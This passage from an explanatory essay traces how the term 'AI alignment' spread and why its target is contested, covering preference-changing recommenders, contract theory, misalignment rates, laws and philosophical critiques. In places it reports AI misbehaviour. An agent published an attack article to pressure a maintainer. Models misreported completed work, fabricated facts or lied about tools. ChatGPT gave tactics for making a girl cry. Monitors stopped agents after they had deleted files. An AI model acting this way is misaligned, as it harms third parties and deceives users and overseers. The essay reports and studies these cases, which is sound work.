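All of these models treat people's preferences as something the system finds. A recommender system or a chatbot may also change them, which leaves more than one candidate for the target. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024, with Russell as a co-author) models this case. It starts from the standard model of step-by-step decisions, in which a system's actions change the state of the world and a fixed reward function scores each step. In the paper's version, actions can also change θ, and each value of θ has its own reward function.

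Their main example is Bob, whose recommender system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob values being left alone at 10 and being shown conspiracy theories at −100. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values further exposure at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system then does nothing, he returns to his natural state.

Suppose the system maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each step. Over three steps, leaving him alone earns 30. Showing him conspiracies costs 100 at first and then earns 100 twice, for a total of 100, so the system converts him. It makes no mistake about what he wants at any moment. The result depends on whose judgement the designer decides to count:

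| Whose judgement counts | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each step | Converts him if it has at least three steps |
| Bob's at the end | Converts him even if it has only one step |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone, but keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he was one already |
| Every Bob who might exist, compared with doing nothing | Does nothing |

Carroll and colleagues compared eight such rules, and each either allowed influence that seems wrong or made the system too cautious to be much use. Counting only Bob's first judgement can push people away from who they are, even though it seems to guard against manipulation. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. A system that serves his first preference makes him a poet and keeps him one. Systems that consider only immediate results are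 not reliably safer, because clickbait gets clicks at once and loses the user's trust only later.

Another of the eight rules treats one set of preferences as correct and ignores the rest. Carroll and colleagues put Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition in this group, since it relies on what people would want if they knew more. The rule works if someone chooses the set well, but the mathematics provides no way to choose it. In their example, Diana is tired and on the sofa. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want now but would welcome once she had started. The states, actions and numbers are the same as in Bob's case. Many people think the trainer should nudge Diana and the recommender should leave Bob alone, but a formula that uses only those inputs must give the same result for both.

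Carroll and colleagues accept the obvious objection that the model leaves out whatever makes the cases different, such as deception, but they doubt that designers could ever include everything that matters.

A designer might also try to restore a fixed target by making θ part of the state, so that one reward function covers every version of Bob. The designer would still have to decide which version of Bob judges each step. Carroll and colleagues proved that once someone has chosen a rule for scoring whole histories, the designer can always rewrite the problem as a standard one with a fixed reward function. In cases like Bob's, the fixed target therefore depends on a choice that the evidence about him does not determine.

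In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) replied that designers should stop treating influence as something to avoid. They cited decades of research in which preferences shift with age, mood, the wording of a question and the act of choosing. They also criticised the rule in the last row of the table because it would often recommend doing nothing, which always passes its test. They proposed limits on how a system may change people. For example, it should not set a person's short-term wants against their deeper values, and the person should not regret the outcome.

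The second of these limits would not protect Bob, because as a conspiracy theorist he has no regrets. Kanwal and Tran therefore need their separate limits on manipulation and on distorting beliefs, and someone has to decide how strict each limit is. Their system also tries to increase R*, a person's "true experienced well-being", which nobody can observe directly. They let preferences change freely, but they still have a target that is independent of the system and deeper than preferences.

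### When nobody can write the target down

In Bob's case there are too many complete targets. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) considers the opposite case, in which nobody can produce even one. It compares a reward function to a contract. In theory, a principal could align an agent perfectly with a complete contract, which sets the agent's pay for every action in every possible situation. Economists and lawyers have long known that people can almost never write one. For example, a farmer who promises to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 has not said what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

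Some of the reasons for this are practical. People can't think of everything, and writing down what they do think of is expensive. If each of 30 objects might or might not be in a robot's way, there are more than a billion possible arrangements. Some things that matter are also hard to describe or check. People also leave gaps on purpose, because they expect to know more later and would rather renegotiate or let a court decide. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield found a parallel in AI for nearly every reason, and concluded that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

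"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" illustrates the difference between contracts and rewards with an example from the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". A robot earns reward for carrying boxes across a room, and one day there is a vase in its path. The reward function doesn't mention vases, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker would walk around the vase even if her contract didn't mention it, because law and custom supply the missing terms. She knows that her employer, a court or her neighbours would blame her for breaking it, and she would probably feel bad herself.

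A gap is also easier to notice in a contract than in a reward function. A court can see that a contract doesn't mention vases, but a reward function gives a number for every outcome, so leaving out the vase amounts to giving it a value of zero. Uncertainty of the kind in CIRL helps only if the robot's set of possible goals includes some in which vases matter. If the robot gives those goals zero probability, no amount of evidence will raise it, even if the set has 10⁴⁰⁰ members.

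Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted AI systems that can predict what a community would condemn in the circumstances and count that against an action. They thought a list of social norms for the robot would be as impossible to write as a complete contract. People may want the vase broken if the boxes hold urgent medical supplies, or may care about it even more if it is sacred. What a community condemns is a pattern in how the group behaves, and the two argued that it does not reduce to anyone's individual preferences. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extended the argument to language models, which have far too many possible outputs for anyone to specify the right reward for each.

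The argument only partly supports the conclusion that no target exists. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield define a misaligned system as one whose reward function differs from the true welfare of the relevant people, which implies that such a true welfare exists. In many of their cases, such as the ordinary vase, people know what they want but haven't said it. When a contract leaves a question to a future court, however, there may be no answer until the court rules. A system can still be faithful to such an agreement by asking, waiting and following the ruling, so having a procedure for completing the target matters more than having it complete from the start.

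### Which assumptions the mathematics needs

Of the five assumptions, the easiest to drop is that the target stays fixed. A robot that tracks its owner's changing taste is aligned with her in an ordinary sense, and arguably more so than one that keeps serving coffee after she has stopped wanting it. Her taste can change while the rule that the robot should serve her current taste stays fixed.

The models can also work without a single target, but a system that has to act still needs a way to choose when people disagree. Majority rule, average benefit and proportional shares can each lead to a different choice for the same people. A designer who picks one is making a decision about fairness and should not present it as a discovery about what people want. Requiring everyone's approval avoids that decision but often leaves the system with no permitted action.

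The mathematics also doesn't require that only the system adjusts, since the human in CIRL changes how she acts and Bob changes what he values. A model must define what counts as missing the target, but the people using the system don't have to be able to calculate the deviation. They do need some evidence of it for training.

The assumption that the target exists independently is the hardest to give up. It can be weakened a good deal, since the target may be unfinished, and people may revise it or leave part of it to a court. But if the target were whatever people want after using the system, the recommender could become aligned by changing what Bob wants, much as a mechanic could "align" a wheel by rewriting the specification to match it. To call that a failure, a designer needs some standard that the system cannot satisfy just by changing the people it serves.

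## How the word spread to companies and governments, 2018 to 2026

While Christiano and Dai argued over what "alignment" should mean, other people were making it the usual name for the goal problem. In April 2018 Rohin Shah, who had defended Christiano's definition, started the Alignment Newsletter, a regular summary of new research. The Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, opened that July.

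A large company took up the word that November, when Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). This research agenda addressed the "agent alignment problem" of how to create agents that behave as the user intends. They proposed to learn a reward function from the user's feedback and train the agent to maximise it. When a task was too complicated for a person to judge, agents already trained this way would help the user evaluate the next agent. The problem can arise without superintelligence, for example when someone wants a robot to tidy a room but cannot write down what counts as tidy. Leike and colleagues set aside the question of whose preferences an agent should follow, so their target was closer to Christiano's than to MIRI's.

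In April 2020 Wikipedia's editors replaced "motivation control", a phrase close to Bostrom's "motivation selection", with "alignment". Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* brought the word to general readers that October. Christian, an American science writer, applied it to future machines and to systems already in use, such as the risk scores that American courts consult about defendants. The American Academy of Religion's *Co-Sponsorship In-person November Annual Meeting 2026* includes a proposal for a session on AI and power that calls "alignment" a "key buzzword for AI ethics", especially since Christian's book.

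Within the field, "alignment" still had a narrower meaning. A researcher who later became a founding research director of what is now the UK AI Security Institute wrote in a 2021 doctoral thesis that "AI alignment" had become more popular than "AI safety" and was more specific to the risk of human extinction. According to the same researcher's essay *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, researchers adopted "safety" around 2015 partly to make concern about extinction respectable, by grouping it with problems like crashes of self-driving cars. The essay quotes another researcher who said more recently, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff," and suggests that the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

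### Models that did not follow instructions

The sequel, *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, dates the change to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict the next piece of internet text, so it did not follow instructions. It could translate, but users had to trick it into doing so. To get the French for "apple", a user could type a list with "strawberry" next to "fraise" and "orange" next to "orange", then write "apple" and leave the rest of the line blank for GPT-3 to fill in "pomme". Problems that most AI researchers had dismissed as nonsense became central to their work almost overnight, because anyone could now see a difference between what a system could do and what it did when asked.

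OpenAI's remedy was InstructGPT, which Long Ouyang and colleagues described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same request. The researchers used preference learning to turn these rankings into a reward function, which scores answers, and trained the model to earn a high reward. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

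Ouyang and colleagues began by noting that large language models can produce untruthful, toxic or unhelpful answers. "In other words," they wrote, "these models are not aligned with their users." Christiano and Leike were among the co-authors, but this use of "aligned" is looser than Christiano's in 2018. He had counted an assistant as aligned if it was trying to help, even when it got something wrong, whereas the InstructGPT paper treats a wrong answer as a sign of misalignment. The difference hardly mattered for GPT-3, which was not trying to help anyone, but it matters for later models that mostly do what users ask and still make mistakes.

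Ouyang and colleagues said they were aligning the model to the user's intention, but the training data recorded the contractors' rankings, and two contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. The researchers openly discussed whom they were aligning the model to. The contractors followed instructions from OpenAI's researchers, and most of the requests came from OpenAI's customers, so all three groups influenced the result. The researchers did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences.

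*Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* distinguishes getting language models to do what people want from getting them to want to do it. Researchers increasingly used "alignment" for the first, although the word originally meant the second. The change also hid what the essay calls the assurance problem, the problem of telling whether they have succeeded. When a company calls its model aligned, it means that the model seems aligned to its staff, but a model could behave well throughout testing for reasons that would not hold outside it.

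### A stage in making a product

By 2023 "alignment" was also the name of a step in production, which a company carries out after a model's main training and before its release. In 2021 Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI employees, had defined an aligned assistant as one that is helpful, honest and harmless, which are qualities a person can look for in an answer. In its technical report on GPT-4 (2023), OpenAI credited a "post-training alignment process" with making the model more factual and better behaved.

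Researchers used "alignment tuning" to mean training on example answers followed by training on preferences. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), by Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues, called alignment tuning the standard way to turn a raw language model into an assistant. When they compared raw and tuned models, the raw model's first choice for the next piece of text was usually the same as the tuned model's. The differences were mainly in style, such as transitions and safety disclaimers. For *LIMA* (2023), Chunting Zhou and colleagues trained a model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples and got a capable assistant. They proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which says that a model learns nearly everything it knows in its main training and that alignment teaches it which format to use when talking to people.

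A superficial alignment hypothesis would be hard to understand under MIRI's 2014 definition, in which alignment was about what a powerful system reliably pursues. OpenAI gave this older problem a new name in July 2023, when Leike, who had moved there from DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, set up a "Superalignment" team. The team aimed to work out within four years how to make AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far, but disbanded the team in May 2024 after both leaders left. Critics thought the commercial meaning had prevailed. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* complained that people who claimed to be preventing extinction were really working on "building a product that people will pay for".

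The laboratories still use both meanings. On its Alignment Research Blog, OpenAI lists both a statistical method for choosing conversations to review and an essay by Jakub Pachocki, Sutskever's successor as chief scientist, that calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination as AI becomes more capable. Companies may have adopted the word easily because managers already used it. A Language Log reader who works in technology remembered raising a concern with a manager, who replied, "I am totally aligned with you".

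### What researchers said they were aiming at

Academic conferences followed the companies. AAAI gave alignment a special track at its 2025 conference in Philadelphia, and two of the track's five organisers worked at Anthropic. AAAI reused the track's description for its January 2026 conference in Singapore, inviting work on reward functions, resisting malicious users, controlling superintelligent systems, regulations that distribute risk fairly, and involving affected communities in choosing an AI's values (AAAI, 2025). This scope is even broader than that of Yudkowsky's definition on Arbital, which covered only technical work. It also reverses Christiano's 2016 ordering by listing control as one part of alignment.

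*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, July 2026) gives a better idea of what researchers do under this name. The survey started from 37,260 abstracts published between 2022 and August 2025 in the main archive of research on language technology. Dönmez and Falenska searched them for words such as "alignment", "value" and "preferences", removed unrelated topics, and had three people read the remaining 790 titles and abstracts. This left 281 papers about making AI behave in socially desirable ways.

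The readers labelled each paper with its "alignment target", Dönmez and Falenska's term for the behaviour wanted from the system, such as avoiding toxic language. The most common label was "underspecified", used when the abstract did not make the target clear. Safety came next, followed by culture, demographic differences, and bias and fairness. A few papers tried to align a system's humour or wordiness.

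Dönmez and Falenska also sorted the papers by the vocabulary in their abstracts:

| What alignment amounts to | Papers |
|---|---|
| Learning from and optimising for preferences | 75 |
| Reducing bias and unfairness | 45 |
| Refusing harmful requests and resisting attacks | 32 |
| Matching human values | 28 |
| Fitting an individual user | 25 |
| Matching moral judgements | 22 |
| Working across languages | 21 |
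| Being factual and consistent | 17 |
| Fitting different cultures | 16 |

Only 66 of the 281 papers, or 23%, fall into the three groups about values, morals and culture. Papers in the largest group use people's ratings as the standard and seldom examine what those ratings express. Someone may prefer an answer because it is kinder, more accurate or merely longer, but a rating doesn't record the reason.

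Dönmez and Falenska want researchers to separate the behaviour they want from the "normative concept" that makes it desirable. The normative concept is closer to what Russell or Yudkowsky would have called the target. Safety and fairness are kinds of behaviour, while values and social norms are reasons for wanting it. A team that trains a chatbot to avoid insults might appeal to the user's preferences, a culture's rules of politeness, or a moral principle against cruelty. These reasons all support the same behaviour unless a user asks to be insulted for fun. Many papers treated the behaviour and the reason as interchangeable, and many did not make clear whose judgements counted.

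These results probably exaggerate the vagueness somewhat, because the readers assigned the labels from titles and abstracts alone, and a paper might specify its target later in the text. But Dönmez and Falenska read all the papers on values, morals and culture closely and found loose definitions there too. Their archive leaves out most work on superintelligence, which usually appears elsewhere.

### Misalignment as a rate

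In 2026 OpenAI's researchers increasingly wrote about misalignment as a rate per 100,000 conversations. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used AI models to find real ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and then to judge whether misaligned behavior by ChatGPT had caused it. The models scored each problem from 0 (no misalignment) to 7 (most severe). In conversations where the user's mood declined, ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

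The cases ranged from trivial to serious. In one conversation, ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row by asking whether to continue, when it could have taken the next step. Sheahan counted this as misalignment, though only as a borderline breach of the Model Spec. In another conversation, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data without making clear whether whole rows should be deleted. ChatGPT assumed that they should, and the user lost all their data. By Christiano's definition, this would be an honest mistake if ChatGPT was trying to do what the user wanted.

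Other cases involved a third person, like the landlord's letter to his tenant. A user wanted help making a girl cry, and ChatGPT supplied increasingly harsh tactics. Sheahan pointed out that ChatGPT might be misaligned with both people. The judges found the conversation because the user became more anxious, but the rule ChatGPT had broken was meant to protect the girl. When another user asked for a message begging someone for a gift card, ChatGPT wrote it. If the user then deceived someone with the message, OpenAI would treat this as human misuse, not AI misbehaviour.

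OpenAI's use of "alignment" is closer to wheel alignment than Yudkowsky's or Russell's was, because the Model Spec is a written standard that a judge can compare an answer with. But Sheahan also wanted to use people's reactions to find places where the Model Spec gives too little guidance, whereas mechanics do not normally revise a manufacturer's specification in response to drivers' complaints.

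Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, listed the behaviours that OpenAI tracks. Eleven categories are disallowed content, such as sexual material and help with violence. Another eight come under "misalignment":

- confirmation hacking
- claiming real-world experiences
- misrepresenting whether work is complete
- promising to work in the background
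- fabricating facts
- lying about tools
- calculator hacking
- concealing uncertainty

Calculator hacking is a habit GPT-5.1 learned in training of calling its web search tool superficially, as if it were a calculator. Nobody would have predicted it from a definition of human values. All eight categories are ways of behaving, and a judge can look for most of them without settling what the model's ultimate goals are, although it helps to see the model's reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid that reasoning from the judge, the average error in their predictions of how often the categories occurred rose from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. Predictions for concealed uncertainty worsened most, because a judge who sees only a confident answer has trouble telling that the model was uncertain.

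With 100,000 conversations, a single case corresponds to a rate of 0.001%. A behaviour with a true rate of 0.003% would appear three times on average, and the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.00003)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Before releasing a model, OpenAI wants to know how often the model will misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations between users and an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grader then counted the misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in total. When the rate of a behaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the method had correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

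It was less good at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, assuming no change from the previous model did about as well overall. The worst error was for calculator hacking, which Williams and colleagues expected to occur 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations but which occurred 35.2 times. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, such as in how tools behaved, and thought better engineering could fix many of them.

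A rate describes common faults well but poorly summarizes the danger MIRI had in mind in 2014. Suppose two models each misbehave in 10 out of 100,000 conversations. One asks needless questions, and the other deletes files. Severity scores would distinguish them, but neither the scores nor the rates measure what a model would do in a new situation. Williams and colleagues accepted this, and still considered deliberately difficult tests crucial for rare and severe failures.

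It is also not entirely clear what the numbers measure. Sheahan and Carroll asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything it considered misaligned in answers from 15 models by four companies, without giving it a list of misaligned behaviours. Eleven of the models had also been through Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing high-stakes misconduct such as deception and resistance to oversight, and the two tests ranked them in the same order in 53 of 55 pairs. Yet the questions in Sheahan and Carroll's test were mostly short and ordinary, and some users had only said hello. Everyday behaviour may reveal something about how a model acts when the stakes are high. Or both tests may partly measure general quality, so that a model which makes things up or misreads instructions scores badly on either. Sheahan and Carroll considered both explanations and did not know which was right.

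OpenAI also uses the word in an error message. Its system for *Misalignment monitoring* checks whether an AI agent is "properly interpreting the user's instructions" when it handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. If the system stops an agent working through OpenAI's programming interface, the customer's software receives the code "misalignment_policy_violation". The check runs alongside the agent's work, so the agent may already have deleted files before the system stops it. According to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, a stop does not necessarily mean that the agent made a mistake, and users should compare what it did with what they intended. Here, the agent is meant to be aligned with one person's instructions for one task, and that person decides whether it was.

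Anthropic (2026) keeps more of the older meaning in "agentic misalignment", its name for harmful things that AI agents do when acting with considerable independence. In the best-known incident outside a laboratory, a volunteer maintainer of open-source software rejected an agent's contribution, and the agent published an article attacking him to pressure him into changing his mind. Anthropic's researchers look for such behaviour under controlled conditions. Like OpenAI, they rely on what an agent does as evidence, but coercing someone who stands in the way of a goal is close to what Bostrom and Yudkowsky had warned about.

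### The wording of laws and official programmes

Governments began to use "alignment" in this sense in 2023, usually in passing. In November, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. It warned of risks from deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act (2024) repeats the phrase almost exactly and attributes it to "international approaches". Recitals explain a law but do not impose duties. This recital treats "control" as the main problem and alignment as something that control problems relate to. It gives "human intent" as the target of alignment but does not specify which humans.

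Annex XI of the Act instead uses "alignment" for a step in production, the one Lin and colleagues called tuning. It requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to describe how they test and adapt them, "including alignment and fine-tuning", but does not specify what the models should be aligned with. A company could therefore document its alignment under Annex XI and still have the problem that recital 110 describes.

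The EU's code of practice for these companies, published in July 2025, lists misalignment with human intent and misalignment with human values as separate tendencies a model might have, while the recital combines them. But the code calls the risk that companies must assess "loss of control", meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Misalignment is one possible cause.

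The International AI Safety Report, written by experts from about 30 countries and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines alignment more carefully. In the glossary of its January 2025 edition, alignment is an AI's propensity to use its abilities in line with human intentions or values. Depending on the context, the glossary adds, these may be the intentions and values of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. This definition doesn't specify whose should count either, but it makes clear that someone has to decide.

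Britain has used three of the competing words. It founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. That July, the institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside researchers. *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* links the wider move towards "security" to American politics, where the Trump administration and technology companies had treated "AI safety" as a left-wing cause. "Alignment" seems not to have been treated this way, perhaps because it sounded technical. The Alignment Project's scope is broad if it follows Irving's definition of alignment, which refers only to what humans want.

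American texts have mostly used "safety", "security" and "control". The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in July 2023 were organised under safety, security and trust. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, counts a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" among its catastrophic risks. This wording specifies who should be in control more exactly than the European texts do, but doesn't address what happens when the developer and the user want different things.

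In September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, which commits them to internal safety teams and outside auditors, Reuters reported that December. Such auditors examine the company and its procedures as well as its models. Three proposals in Congress would have government evaluators test the most advanced models. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people, Transformer reported, also in December. Applying that rule would require establishing what the developer had intended. None of the three proposals had become law by early December.

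| Text | Main term | Whose aims count |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration and recital 110 of the AI Act | Control, related to alignment | "Human intent" |
| Annex XI of the AI Act | Alignment, as a production step | Not named |
| EU code of practice | Loss of control | Human intent and human values, separately |
| International AI Safety Report | Alignment | Developers, users, communities or society |
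| UK Alignment Project | Alignment | Humans in general |
| California's frontier AI law | Control | Developer or user |

Legislators have a practical reason to write "control". A regulator can test whether an operator can shut a model down, and people who disagree about values can accept the same test. Testing whether a model matches human intent requires deciding whose intent counts, which most of these texts leave unspecified.

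### The return of "control"

Some people in the field had also gone back to the older word, "control." Russell used it in the subtitle of his 2019 book, just as "alignment" was catching on elsewhere, although his remedy was still a machine that defers to people. In his view, people keep control if machines have the right kind of objective.

When Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, announced a team to build superintelligence, he promised systems that would be subordinate and controllable (Digital Watch, *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft*). Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists "loss of control" among the dangers the company checks for, and defines it much as the EU's code does, by whether people can still direct, modify and shut down the model. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models that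 ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail a task if it can only complete it by getting around the rules.

Microsoft's draft allows for a model with good aims, but it is written for the case where the aims turn out to be bad. Yudkowsky disliked the word "control" because it evoked that case. The draft's shutdown rule applies whether or not the model has understood what its users want, so a company can adopt the rule before anyone has agreed on what the model should aim for. The rule does require a narrower decision about who may order a model to stop. A user, an employer and Microsoft might want different models stopped at different times.

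## The objection that there is no single target, 2018 to 2026

A rule about who may stop a model doesn't settle what the model should aim for while it runs. Laws and companies have usually answered that question with a phrase such as "human values" or "human intent", which sounds like a single target. Since 2018 a series of critics have argued that there is no single target, variously because one person's values may conflict with each other, because different people's values may conflict, or because anyone's values may change. A designer could respond to each of these problems in a different way.

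### Conflicts within one person's values

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argued that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a utility function. Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist at the nonprofit Partnership on AI, had circulated the paper at the end of 2018. He set aside the most famous result in social choice, the theory of how groups can combine their members' preferences. That result is Kenneth Arrow's proof that no voting rule can turn individual rankings into a collective one while meeting a few mild conditions. It depends on restrictions that may not apply to an AI, such as the assumption that nobody can compare the strength of different people's preferences. Later writers still often describe the paper as applying results from social choice.

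His theorems come instead from population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes containing different numbers of people. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius had proved that several plausible judgements about such outcomes cannot all be true. The simplest version uses four judgements. Here, 100 stands for a wonderful life, and 1, 2 and 3 stand for lives barely worth living.

1. Begin with 1,000 people at 100.
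2. Raise them to 101 and add a million people at 1. The original people are better off and the new ones have lives worth living, so this is no worse.
3. Now put all 1,001,000 people at 2. The total, the average and the equality of welfare all go up, so this is no worse either.
4. Raise everyone to 3, which is plainly better.

The crowd at 3 is therefore better than the original thousand. But many people also think that some excellent population is at least as good as any crowd of people whose lives are barely worth living, however large the crowd. If the original thousand are such a population, they would be both at least as good as the crowd and worse than it.

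A utility function gives each outcome a number, so it ranks all outcomes in a single order that cannot contain a loop. Any utility function must therefore conflict with at least one of the four judgements. Eckersley pointed out that learning the function from people does not avoid the problem, because people who compare such outcomes two at a time will make judgements that form the loop.

He proposed making the system unsure, either by letting it treat some pairs of outcomes as incomparable or by having it give each comparison a probability. For the first option, he proved that at least two comparisons in a loop must be in doubt, because if only one were, the others would settle it. For the second, every complete ranking breaks at least one judgement in the loop, so the judgements' probabilities of being broken add up to at least 1. In a loop of *n* judgements, at least one must therefore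 have a probability of 1/*n* or more of being broken. With four judgements, the system cannot be more than 75% confident in every one.

An uncertain system could ask a person, choose at random, look for a clearly better option or do nothing. Eckersley admitted that none of these is ideal. He suggested, for example, that the system might act when one option is better than the rest by some margin, and otherwise ask a person.

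This objection is in one way deeper than disagreement between people, since the loop would arise even for an AI that served only one person. But the proofs are about how many people exist and how well they live. A chatbot that helps with email never decides this, although a hospital system that allocates doctors' time might. Eckersley expected similar conflicts between goods such as freedom, knowledge and fairness, but offered this only as a conjecture. Some philosophers avoid the loop by accepting that the vast crowd is better. Eckersley's probabilities are also compatible with a correct ranking that nobody knows. His argument rules out a target that both ranks every pair of outcomes and agrees with all four judgements.

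### Six targets and the search for fair principles

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, asked what kind of thing the target is. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, noticed that Wiener had written of what people "really desire", the Asilomar principles of human values, and Leike and colleagues of the user's intentions. These sound alike, but a system could match one and miss the others. Gabriel distinguished six candidates:

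| Target | What the system does | Gabriel's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the user tells it to do | It may take them too literally, as with King Midas |
| Expressed intentions | What the user means | The user may be misinformed or mean to do harm |
| Revealed preferences | What the user's behaviour suggests | People choose things that harm them, and deprived people learn to want little |
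| Informed preferences | What the user would want if rational and informed | A well-informed person can still want to hurt others |
| Interests | What is objectively best for the user | Stealing may be in someone's interest |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it | People disagree about which values to use and who should choose them |

Gabriel preferred the last of these, expressed as principles, because principles can combine the others. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for example, would let people direct a system as they like unless the result harms someone else. An assistant that followed it would refuse to forge the landlord's letter but help him write an honest one.

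He also doubted what he called the simple thesis, that researchers can solve the technical problem first and load whatever values they like afterwards. The most promising method at the time was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. This resembles utilitarianism, which also tries to maximise a total. It has much less in common with rights that no amount of benefit to others can override. The way people build a system may limit which targets they can give it. If so, Roko's comparison with an engine that will take the driver anywhere is too simple. The worry is probably smaller now that companies train language models on written principles, since a written principle can describe a right as easily as a total to maximise, though a model may still learn the principle imperfectly.

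Gabriel's main argument was that building even the true morality into a powerful AI would impose it on people who reject it. Someone who had discovered that morality could not expect to convince everyone else by evidence and reason alone, a fact that the political philosopher John Rawls called reasonable pluralism. Gabriel therefore considered three ways of finding principles that people could accept while still disagreeing about morality.

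One approach is to look for an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principles for different reasons. For example, some people support human rights because they think life is sacred, and others because rights restrain the state. Prohibitions on violence have the widest support, but they only cover what a system should avoid. Rights to food, health care or education would give it more to aim for, but fewer people accept them.

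Another way is Rawls's veil of ignorance. People imagine choosing principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society, so they cannot favour themselves. Gabriel thought they would want AI to be safe and to leave room for human control. He suggested more tentatively that they would want it to benefit the worst-off most. The last way is for people to discuss principles and vote on them.

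Gabriel cited a review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that they converged on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But these words meant different things in different documents, companies produced more of the documents than any other source, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America had little part in writing them. People who agree that AI should be fair may still disagree about whether fairness requires an unbiased procedure or an equal share of the benefits. So the convergence is weak evidence that a common target exists, and Gabriel thought it premature to speak of a consensus.

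### Standards for roles instead of preferences

Two of Gabriel's six candidates were kinds of preference, and preferences remained the usual target in practice. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, called the usual practice "preferentist" and broke it down into four theses:

- People act roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility function can represent.
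- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and designers should hold AI systems to this standard.
- An AI aligned with one person maximises the satisfaction of that person's preferences.
- An AI aligned with many people maximises the satisfaction of their combined preferences.

By their account, most approaches to alignment rely on at least two of these.

Against the first, they argued that people construct their preferences from more basic values and reasons, and sometimes haven't constructed one yet. Suppose Maria is choosing between jobs as a nurse and as a musician and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, a small rise in the nurse's pay would settle the matter, but it doesn't, because she has no way to weigh the values on each side against each other. A utility function cannot represent this, since it has to rank one job above the other or rate them exactly equal.

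The traditional argument for the second thesis is that someone like Maria can be exploited. She swaps her nursing job for the musician's job, since she doesn't prefer either, then swaps that for a nursing job with lower pay, and ends up worse off than when she started. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite recent work that blocks this argument by having the agent never accept an option worse than one it has already turned down. Maria gave up the better-paid nursing job, so she would refuse the lower-paid one. An agent can therefore be rational without ranking everything, which supports Eckersley's proposal from a different direction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that expected utility theory covers how an agent should satisfy its preferences, but not which preferences are acceptable.

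They think the third thesis fails because preferences depend on context, other people and time. The example of Bob's recommender had already illustrated the dependence on time, and Micah Carroll worked on both papers.

The fourth has a theorem behind it, which the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that every person and the AI all obey the axioms of expected utility theory, that they share the same beliefs, and that the AI prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

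U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Maria's case violates the first condition. Even if that condition held, somebody would have to choose the weights, and comparing one person's utility with another's requires a moral judgement that the theory does not provide. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues added that no developer who could realistically build an impartial planner for all humanity has an incentive to do so.

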